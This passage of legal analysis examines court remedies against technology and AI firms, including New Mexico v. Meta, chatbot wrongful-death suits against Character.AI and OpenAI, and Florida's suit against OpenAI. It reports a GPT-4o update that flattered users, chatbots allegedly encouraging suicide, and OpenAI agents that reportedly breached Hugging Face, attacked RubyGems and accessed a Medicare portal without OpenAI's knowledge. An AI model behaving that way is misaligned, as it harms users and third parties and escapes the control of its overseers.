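Copyright law gives plaintiffs a clearer basis for asking a court to have a model destroyed. American courts may order the destruction of infringing copies and of materials used to make them. Samuelson (2024), in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, counted 16 lawsuits against developers of generative AI, four of which explicitly asked for the destruction of models. The *New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles.

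Samuelson gives several reasons why judges might refuse to order a model destroyed. Judges have discretion over destruction, as they do over injunctions, and can consider the lawful material in the training data, the money invested in the model and the public's interest in using it. Even if copying a work to train a model is unlawful, the finished model may not be an infringing copy, because models do not generally contain recognizable versions of the works. And if people have already downloaded a model, its developer can destroy only the copies it holds.

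Damages in these cases can be just as disproportionate. Without proving any loss, a copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500,000 books, damages could total between $375 million and $75 billion. Samuelson notes that such sums could bankrupt most AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

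In the largest settlement so far, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, so Anthropic had to destroy what he had found unlawful. Other developers could learn from the price that buying books is cheaper than pirating them, and the public could still use the models.

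## New Mexico v. Meta: penalties and a court order against the same company

Most of the companies in those cases settled before a judge had to choose a remedy. Meta went to trial in New Mexico, and in 2026 a state court imposed both a civil penalty and an injunction on the company over harm to children. The case mainly concerns Facebook and Instagram, but the injunction also covers Meta's AI chatbots.

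Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children and that the platforms were a public nuisance. Judge Bryan Biedscheid divided the case into two phases. A jury heard the deception claims in February and March 2026, and he heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May. He ruled on August 6 in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

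### A penalty for each misled child

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. To count violations, the judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). At $5,000 each, that would have required about 420,000 violations.

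Meta received this penalty for misleading people about its platforms. A company can avoid such a penalty by making its product as safe as it claims or by claiming less. The nuisance phase dealt with the platforms themselves.

### Why the judge called the platforms a nuisance

A public nuisance has to interfere with a right that the whole public shares. The judge gave the example of a polluted stream. Depriving a hundred landowners of water for their own land does not by itself make the pollution a public nuisance, but closing a public beach or killing fish that anyone had a right to catch does. Earlier New Mexico cases involved a noisy dance hall, a junk yard and a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater.

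Meta argued that its services are private, but the judge replied that the harm had spread to public schools, hospitals and the police. Teachers described constant disruption from Instagram, and a psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency-room hallways while waiting for beds. A police commander said that most of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation were "junk tips".

The evidence that Meta caused the harm is less direct. Zachary Ward, one of the state's experts, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate that 21 percent of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He adjusted for other causes the survey measured, but it could not have measured all of them. His estimate also covers social media as a whole, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Criminals who extort children with sexual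 images mainly use Snapchat. The judge relied on educators who named Instagram as the worst source of trouble in their schools, and held that Meta only had to be a substantial cause of the nuisance, not the only one.

The state itself sued, so the obstacle in *Lyons* did not arise, and Torrez only had to show that harm to the public was continuing or highly probable. Florida makes a similar claim against OpenAI.

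Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court may make the owner stop the emissions and clean up the damage, but should not close the factory, interfere with its production or make the owner treat unrelated illnesses. The judge accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

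### An injunction in the form of money

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, in addition to the $375 million penalty. He treated the payment as part of the abatement, although it resembles damages, because New Mexico's nuisance statute provides only for abatement and federal courts have concluded that it does not allow damages. He cited a 1974 case in which the state's highest court upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to install new water lines after its sewage plant had polluted nearby groundwater. He reasoned that if a court can order a polluter to build something, it can also order the polluter to pay for the work in advance.

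A plaintiff can spend damages freely, but the fund can pay only for services that the judge listed:

- $420 million for treatment;
- $90 million for screening and assessment;
- $33 million for awareness and prevention;
- $24 million for referrals, coordination and running the programs.

The state had asked for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). Its expert had proposed a 15-year program. The judge allowed five years, because a longer program would treat harms that did not yet exist, and he refused to make Meta pay for new clinics. He also reduced the sum because other social media companies shared the blame. He found no earlier New Mexico case that had created such a fund, so he relied on rulings from other states, including one against makers of lead paint in California. The lack of a New Mexico precedent gives Meta an obvious argument on appeal.

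Like the permanent damages in *Boomer*, the fund is a weak incentive because its size is fixed. Meta would owe $567 million even if it halved the harm next year. The prospect of a similar bill may deter other companies, but only the rest of the order gives Meta a reason to change its platforms further.

### What the judge ordered and refused

The changes apply only to accounts in New Mexico and last five years. Meta must report on its progress every June and December.

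| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | No romantic or sexualized exchanges with users under 18, and none with adults that simulate or discuss one with a minor | – |
| Time | A limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 | Limits on infinite scroll and autoplay |
| Notifications and "likes" | No push notifications to minors at night or in school hours, with some exceptions; like counts hidden by default | – |
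| Contact with adults | No recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults, and no messages from those adults | A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook |
| Recommended posts | – | Changes to the algorithm |
| Age | Better estimates of users' ages; deletion of accounts that belong to children under 13 | Mandatory checks that require children's personal data |
| Oversight | Reports every six months | An independent monitor |

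The monthly limit averages three hours a day. The most active 1 percent of Facebook's teenage users in New Mexico spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would cut their use by more than a third but would not change how much most teenagers use it.

The chatbot order is the part of the case closest to an order against an AI developer. Meta had argued at length that teenagers constantly get around its age checks, yet it expressed what the judge called "exasperated surprise" that they also misused its chatbots. He found such misuse entirely foreseeable. His order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" these conversations, which taken literally means that one bad reply would violate it. The order doesn't define "romantic", set a tolerable failure rate or require a test.

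Under one of the few numerical targets, Meta must report the rate at which it detects new images of child sexual abuse and improve that rate by at least 5 percent within five years. Meta measures the starting rate itself, and reporting a low one would make the target easier to meet.

The judge called the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational", an objection federal courts also make to unspecific injunctions. He also thought that granting them would be like putting a factory into receivership, because the court would be running the part of the business that selects what people see. He refused to appoint a monitor for similar reasons. The state had not said what the monitor would measure, so the monitor would have had to decide both what to measure and what levels were acceptable. He left open appointing one later if particular terms kept causing disputes.

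The judge accepted that infinite scroll and autoplay contribute to compulsive use, but every large platform has them and only Meta was in court. A limit on Meta alone could send teenagers to TikTok without protecting them. He thought legislatures should regulate such features across the industry. This reasoning would often favor an AI developer too, because users can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Damages against a single company also put it at a disadvantage, but leave it free to look for the response that loses the fewest users.

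Federal privacy law limited what the judge could order on age checks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars online services from knowingly collecting personal information from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting consent, and asking a child to prove her age collects such information. The Federal Trade Commission said in early 2026 that it would not enforce the law against some age checks, but the judge noted that the agency could change its policy. He therefore adopted Meta's own proposal, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". It includes asking for proof of age when Meta's software predicts that a user is under 13, which is hard to reconcile with his reading of the privacy law.

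Weak age checks undermine the rest of the order. A 15-year-old who convinces Meta that he is 25 gets no time limit and no protection from a romantic chatbot. The judge described age verification as the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents.

### Section 230 and the line between design and content

Meta's main defense was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta.

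In New Mexico courts, Section 230 protects a defendant only if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and another person provided the information. The state's lawyers planned their case around this test. In a briefing for legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) said it built the case on Meta's own conduct, not on how Meta moderated content.

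The judge agreed that the state was suing over design. No binding decision settled the question, so he relied on rulings from other jurisdictions. A federal appeals court had let plaintiffs proceed with a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous behavior. Nevada's highest court had allowed a claim that TikTok deliberately made its app addictive to children.

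Section 230 mattered again when the judge chose the remedies. He ranked Meta's features by how closely they were tied to other people's posts. Push notifications often arrive when the user isn't in the app, and a like count is a number that Meta adds to a post, so he could restrict both without altering any content. He thought that restricting autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, because those features directly affect how users see posts and advertisements.

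One of the decisions he relied on fits poorly with that conclusion. A federal appeals court had allowed claims against TikTok for recommending a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died copying it. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not protect. If that is right, Section 230 should not stop a judge from ordering changes to Meta's recommendations. The First Amendment would become the larger obstacle, since the recommendations would be Meta's own speech.

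A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than Meta has for its feeds. The chatbot composes its own replies, so the developer would struggle to show that someone else provided them. The judge did not discuss Section 230 in the part of his ruling on chatbots.

### Why an order about speech meets a stricter test

The First Amendment also limits damages. A politician who sues a newspaper for libel must prove that the paper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. But American courts are much more suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance, which they call prior restraints.

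The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), also involved a public nuisance. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance, and a court used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of tolerating gangsters. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order five to four, noting that the officials could still sue for libel. The Constitution therefore allowed damages for the articles but not the injunction.

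Timing explains much of the difference. A court awards damages after seeing the words and hearing evidence of the harm they did, but it has to guess at both when it forbids future speech, and a broad order will usually cover some lawful speech as well. A defendant can also normally postpone paying damages until it has finished its appeals. Someone who disobeys an injunction can often be punished for contempt even if a higher court later finds the order unconstitutional, so most people stay silent in the meantime.

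Orders that apply regardless of what anyone says face an easier First Amendment test, though they still must not restrict more speech than necessary. The ban on notifications at night is one example, because it applies whatever a notification says. The 90-hour limit also applies regardless of content, but it shuts teenagers who reach it out of every conversation on the platform. The judge did not analyze that limit separately under the First Amendment.

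The chatbot order is harder to defend as a rule about design, because whether a conversation is romantic or sexual depends on its words. States can keep minors from seeing some sexual material that adults may see, which helps New Mexico, but not every romantic conversation is sexual. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

The judge relied on warnings where he could not restrict features. Meta must regularly show all its users in New Mexico a banner with links to safety information, and show new users under 18 a daily screen about risks and tools for their first 30 days. These warnings raise a different free-speech problem, because the state must approve their text and Meta can object to being forced to speak. In October 2026 a Washington state judge paused an injunction that required Meta to comply with a law on disclosing political advertising. Law360's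 *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that the pause lasts while Meta asks the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether that law is constitutional.

Because of these limits, payments can address harms that an order to change the product can't. The judge found a nuisance partly because Meta's recommendations steer teenagers toward harmful material and adults toward children. The fund pays to treat the resulting harm, but the post recommendations stay the same. If damages had depended on the amount of harm, Meta would have had a reason to improve those recommendations without a judge telling it which posts to show.

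### Whether the case made Meta safer

The judge found that Meta "made significant improvements to adolescent protections" while the case was pending. This finding fits the idea that the threat of liability encourages safety investment, but it does not show which pressure led Meta to act. Meta faced penalties and an injunction in New Mexico, lawsuits from dozens of other states, proposed federal legislation and years of bad publicity. It also had a tactical reason to improve, since a judge is likely to order less from a company that has already acted.

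Meta's tactic seems to have worked. The judge wrote that he was largely adopting Meta's proposals on addictive use and requiring the company to keep them in place. He also adopted almost all of Meta's list on age checks. A company that arrives in court with a working safeguard can therefore influence the order, which gives it a reason to develop safeguards, but also a reason to offer the ones that cost it least. Much of the order binds Meta to measures it had already adopted or offered, so the order changes Meta's behavior less than the list of terms suggests.

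Even so, Meta can no longer drop those measures when public attention moves on. For five years, it can't weaken the minimum protections for minors unless the state or the court agrees, a restriction that a penalty could not have imposed. But because improvements made during a lawsuit can become compulsory, the next defendant may hold back an experimental safeguard that it might want to withdraw later. A judge could reduce that risk by allowing the company to replace a safeguard with any alternative that works as well in tests.

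### A settlement with stricter terms

On August 26, less than three weeks after the ruling, Meta announced a settlement with other states, whose trial against the company was under way in California. The principal agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The terms, which needed a court's approval, include a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., stronger age verification and an independent auditor for five years (Gioino, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

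Several of these terms go further than the New Mexico order. The two-hour daily limit, which parents can lift, comes to about 60 hours a month, compared with 90 in New Mexico. The auditor resembles the monitor that the judge had refused three weeks earlier. A company can agree to terms that a court would hesitate to impose, because its consent removes most of the constitutional objections. But the settlement has no ban on romantic chatbots, as Torrez pointed out, while New Mexico won one by going to trial.

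The settlement also addresses the problem of burdening a single competitor, through a condition that a judge could not have arranged with only Meta in court. About $5.3 billion of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and contributing an equal combined sum, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Meta reaches $18 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

### The appeal

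Meta vowed to appeal the August ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). By late October, the press had not reported that Meta had filed an appeal or posted a bond, a guarantee that the company will pay if it loses the appeal.

If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running during an appeal, so an appeal could postpone the changes but would not shorten the period. By default, New Mexico requires a bond of twice the judgment within 60 days, according to the statute's text in Justia's *2016 New Mexico Statutes* (2016). For the full $942 million, that would be almost $1.9 billion. Meta can afford it, but a small developer might be unable to get a bond and would then have to comply at once.

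Delay would harm teenagers more than it would harm Meta. If an appeal took three years, a child who was 13 at the ruling would be 16 before the protections were secure. Meta might keep some of them anyway, since it proposed many of them, but a court couldn't hold it in contempt if it didn't.

### What the money means to Meta

Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, compare the $942 million with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The judgment equals 1.6 percent of that profit, or less than six days' worth. Meta's shares fell by half a percent after the August ruling, which reduced its market value by roughly $9 billion. That is far more than the judgment, but shares often move that much on an ordinary day.

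But comparing one small state's award with Meta's global profit understates the threat. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the award comes to roughly $450 per resident. At that rate, awards covering the whole country would total about $150 billion, or two and a half years of Meta's profit. The states that settled will get at most about $60 per resident, spread over ten years. Meta therefore had good reason to settle with them, even though it could easily pay New Mexico.

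New Mexico also won a separate privacy case, filed in 2021. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 statements by Meta and its executives had misled the public, many of them about who could see Facebook users' data. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that on October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. That is about five months of Meta's profit and 67 times the penalty imposed under the same statute in the child-safety case.

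The difference comes mainly from how the juries counted violations. The child-safety jury counted minors whom Meta had misled. The privacy jury counted each statement once for every New Mexican who might have seen it, and arrived at almost 44 million violations in a state with 1.4 million Facebook users. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion, but the judge reduced the rate to about $570. Counting each Facebook user once would have capped the penalty at $7 billion, even at $5,000 per violation.

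Meta is expected to appeal. Legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) thought the company had a strong case for a reduction, especially because the state had not proved that particular people saw the statements or relied on them. Meta also argues that the penalty violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. It earlier settled similar claims with 46 states and two territories for only $459 million in total.

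Meta's debt in the privacy case grows by 15 percent a year, or about $10.3 million a day, until Meta pays. Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years. If Meta lost after four years, simple interest would have raised the debt to $40 billion. That rate removes most of the advantage a defendant usually gains by paying late. The public receives no similar compensation when an injunction is delayed, and Mathew has yet to decide whether to also order Meta to change its conduct.

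A penalty is a poor guide to how much a company should spend on safety when it could be $7 billion or $219.5 billion, depending on how a court counts violations. California's SB 243 and SB 53 also set sums per violation. An AI developer cannot estimate its liability under either law until courts decide whether to count users, conversations or individual replies.

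## Lawsuits over chatbots and AI agents

No court has yet had to count violations by a chatbot developer in this way. As of early December 2026, none of the main lawsuits over injuries blamed on chatbots had reached a verdict. Even so, the developers have changed their products while the suits were pending, and one has settled. Florida has asked a judge to go further and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

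### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, in federal court. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

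Garcia asked for compensation and punitive damages. She also asked for an injunction requiring the company to filter harmful content, limit its use of children's data and warn families that the app was unsuitable for minors. A federal judge following *Lyons* might have refused the injunction, since the app could not injure her son again. On the day she sued, the company announced stricter settings for minors and a pop-up message directing suicidal users to a crisis line.

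In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. The judge had to assume for this ruling that Garcia's allegations were true, and Garcia still had to prove them. But the company faced a trial in November 2026 and demands for its internal documents.

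Character Technologies made its largest change on October 29, 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 within a month. The ban went further than the filters and warnings that Garcia had requested. The company's chief executive said that minors made up less than 10 percent of its users.

In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, which made the November trial unnecessary. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company must continue to exclude minors. If it did promise to do so, the families may be the only people who can enforce that promise, and they have little reason to keep checking whether the company complies. The settlement did not prevent public officials from suing, and Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the same month.

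Keeping settlement terms secret also weakens their effect on other developers. OpenAI cannot look up what Character Technologies paid, whereas Tesla's competitors know how much the jury awarded over the Benavides crash.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, four months after he died at 16. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but ChatGPT kept talking to him. Proving this would help them show negligence, because OpenAI would only have needed to act on warnings it already had.

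Besides compensation and punitive damages, the parents asked for an order requiring OpenAI to:

- verify every user's age;
- require parental consent for minors and give parents controls;
- end a conversation when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm;
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- refuse questions about methods in a way that users cannot get around;
- warn users about psychological dependency;
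- stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures;
- submit to an independent monitor's audit every quarter.

Most of these terms are specific enough to test. The fifth cannot be met as written, because even Anthropic's filters against weapons advice let some prompts through. A judge would have to replace it with a maximum failure rate.

A week after the parents sued, OpenAI announced parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from their behavior and apply teenage settings automatically.

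These changes covered part of the parents' list, but the controls are optional and the teenager has to accept the link. The controls therefore help most when a parent already knows and worries about the chatbot, much as Tesla's optional safeguards helped careful drivers most. OpenAI did not adopt the independent monitor, who could have told the public whether the other safeguards worked.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the complaint. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, ChatGPT would have done well under a court order that measured only crisis-line messages, even if its other replies harmed him.

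### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in stages. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made the model so flattering that users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI reversed the update within days. No family had yet sued the company over a death, so embarrassment and complaints apparently prompted the reversal. The rollback restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, which was the one Adam had used before he died, two weeks before the update.

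In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers when users protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

By then GPT-4o was at the center of the litigation. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing plaintiffs, describes the California suits as arising from that model. The model's retirement weakens the plaintiffs' case for an injunction, because they must show that the danger continues in the models that replaced it. It does not affect their claims for damages over what GPT-4o had already done. A useful order would have to describe the forbidden behavior and apply to later models, as Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers does.

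The withdrawals are also relevant to Ben-Shahar's argument that companies avoid recalls because a recall looks like a confession. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court held that the state's rule against using later repairs as evidence does not apply to strict-liability claims, so the plaintiffs may be able to tell a jury about the parental controls and the end of GPT-4o. OpenAI made both changes despite that risk, though it might have acted sooner without it.

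Users who are attached to a model have had less success in court. In March 2026 a Vermont judge refused to block software updates that a man said would destroy four AI "entities" he regarded as autonomous. In the order, published by the Vermont Judiciary, the judge found neither standing nor irreparable harm. This is one trial-court ruling, but it suggests that a developer can replace a model with little legal risk from users attached to it.

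### What moved the developers

| Date | Legal and political pressure | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds a crisis-line message and stricter settings for minors |
| April 2025 | No suit over a death against OpenAI | OpenAI reverses the flattering update |
| August–September 2025 | Raine's parents sue; Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI adds parental controls |
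| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| January–February 2026 | Character Technologies settles; a judge coordinates the California suits against OpenAI | OpenAI starts estimating ages and retires GPT-4o |

The developers made every change before any judgment. The prospect of damages may have prompted them, but Character Technologies had already been under suit for a year when it announced its ban, which came a day after the senators introduced their bill and about two weeks after California enacted SB 243. A company worried mainly about Congress might have done the same.

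To separate these causes, a researcher would need a comparable developer that faced the same press coverage and new laws but no lawsuits. No such developer exists, because the largest chatbot companies all received the Commission's questions and read about the deaths.

The content of the changes is slightly better evidence of the lawsuit's influence than their timing. The parental controls OpenAI announced within a week of the lawsuit resemble what the Raines had asked for, including alerts. This suggests that the lawsuit or the publicity about it prompted the controls, although OpenAI may already have been working on them. It does not show whether the company feared damages or an injunction, because the parents had asked for both.

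### The suits against OpenAI multiply

In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy brought the California cases together before one court in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that there were 12 cases and that he had paused them until a trial judge took over. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 cases by December 1.

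Most of the early plaintiffs were adults or their families. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, lists Adam Raine and a 17-year-old as the only minors. Parental controls would not have helped the adults. Plaintiffs in four of the cases accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against encouraging suicide, which would be strong evidence of negligence if proven.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that a person of his good character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for words about suicide might miss a conversation like that.

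The coordinated cases could be expensive without threatening OpenAI. If all 33 plaintiffs each won $243 million, the amount the jury awarded against Tesla in the Benavides case, including punitive damages, the total would be about $8 billion. That is just under 1 percent of the $850 billion valuation of OpenAI in Florida's complaint. Most plaintiffs would win far less, if they won at all. But the number of suits nearly tripled in ten months, so OpenAI also has to consider the claims that may follow.

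Some lawsuits involve victims who never used the chatbot. In one federal case, a man killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit or wait for the state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg denied both requests.

Another lawsuit concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. The widow of one victim claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.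 The outcome matters for incentives because bystanders and their families cannot put pressure on OpenAI by switching to a competitor, and if OpenAI owes them no duty of care, damages will not give it a reason to protect them either.

### An order within three days

A woman suing as Jane Doe got a court order much faster than any of these plaintiffs could get damages. Her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. In April a court ordered his release because the state had been slow to move him from jail to a mental hospital.

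According to Doe, OpenAI's safety system had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and banned it. The company upheld the ban after a review, then lifted it the next day and apologized for the inconvenience. Doe later reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing.

On Friday, April 10, she asked a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to block him, prevent him from opening new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, and preserve his chat logs. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend his accounts. On Monday, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the accounts to stay suspended until a May 6 hearing, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports.

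The order required only what OpenAI had already agreed to do, but it prevented the company from changing its mind overnight, as Doe alleged it had done before. Compliance was also easy to check, since it depended only on whether the account was suspended. However, the man could still open another account under a different name or use another company's chatbot. Doe could ask for an order about the future because a particular person had threatened her, but most victims cannot say which user or conversation will cause the next injury.

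The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) objects even to this narrow order, pointing out that the man was not a party to the case and could not argue for his own right to use the service. OpenAI also raised its users' free-speech rights at the hearing.

Doe's wider requests would be harder to grant. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that she wants OpenAI to stop offering therapy through ChatGPT, stop ChatGPT from writing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people, and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. An auditor could test the ban on diagnoses by asking ChatGPT for a hundred of them, but to test the safeguards, the auditor would first need a definition of them and an acceptable failure rate.

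Judges seem willing to restrain AI developers when the terms are clear. In February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator while a trademark case was pending, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). Anyone can see whether OpenAI still uses the name, and changing it does not alter how the product works. A year earlier, Lee had refused the music publishers' poorly defined request for an injunction against Anthropic.

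### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state court for Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Several are claims under the state's consumer-protection law over OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as safe and reliable. The rest include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

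The state seeks damages, including punitive damages, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It also seeks permanent injunctions against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent.

The penalty is as hard to predict as Meta's was in New Mexico. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. The maximum penalty would be $300 million if there were 30,000 such children and a court counted each one once, or $30 billion if it counted 3 million misled users.

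OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claim about children's data depended on federal privacy law. Florida had disclaimed all federal claims in its complaint to avoid this. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. By September 10 a federal judge had sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction. The dispute took most of the summer, during which OpenAI could keep offering ChatGPT.

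On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the judge to stop while the case is pending:

- the development of new models without independent safety guardrails;
- the use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida;
- the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent and other protections;
- misrepresentations of ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
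- ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person;
- the prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged.

### The agent incidents

Florida's main new evidence concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using websites. According to the motion, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software components. They also tried to hack US government websites and gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Sutton (2026) notes in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the agents did some of this without OpenAI's knowledge.

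The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI does not fully control its agents. They also show why waiting for damages suits could be risky, because a victim may not know it has been attacked. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

But they fit poorly with the lawsuit. Florida sued over what ChatGPT tells its users and what OpenAI tells its customers. It filed the complaint before the Medicare breach, and none of the named victims is a Florida consumer whom OpenAI's advertising misled. OpenAI can object to stopping its research over misleading advertisements, much as the Supreme Court in *Winter* objected to stopping the Navy's training over a missing document. The negligence count does accuse the company of testing ChatGPT inadequately, which gives Florida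 some connection to argue from, and the state could amend its complaint to cover agents.

Florida must also show that harm is likely to continue. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company may have improved its controls since then, or it may not yet have found or published the later cases. A judge would need to see OpenAI's internal records to tell which.

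If each incident that a developer discloses makes a halt more likely, relying on those disclosures gives other developers a reason to look less hard for misbehavior. Ben-Shahar describes manufacturers who similarly avoid researching a possible danger. California's SB 53 limits this problem by requiring the largest developers to report serious incidents, but they can't report incidents they miss because they didn't look for them.

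### Tied to the mast

Florida's most unusual argument is that OpenAI's leaders themselves want restraint. In its motion, Florida calls this a rare case in which the defendants have publicly endorsed the injunction, and writes that "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors bind him so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down".

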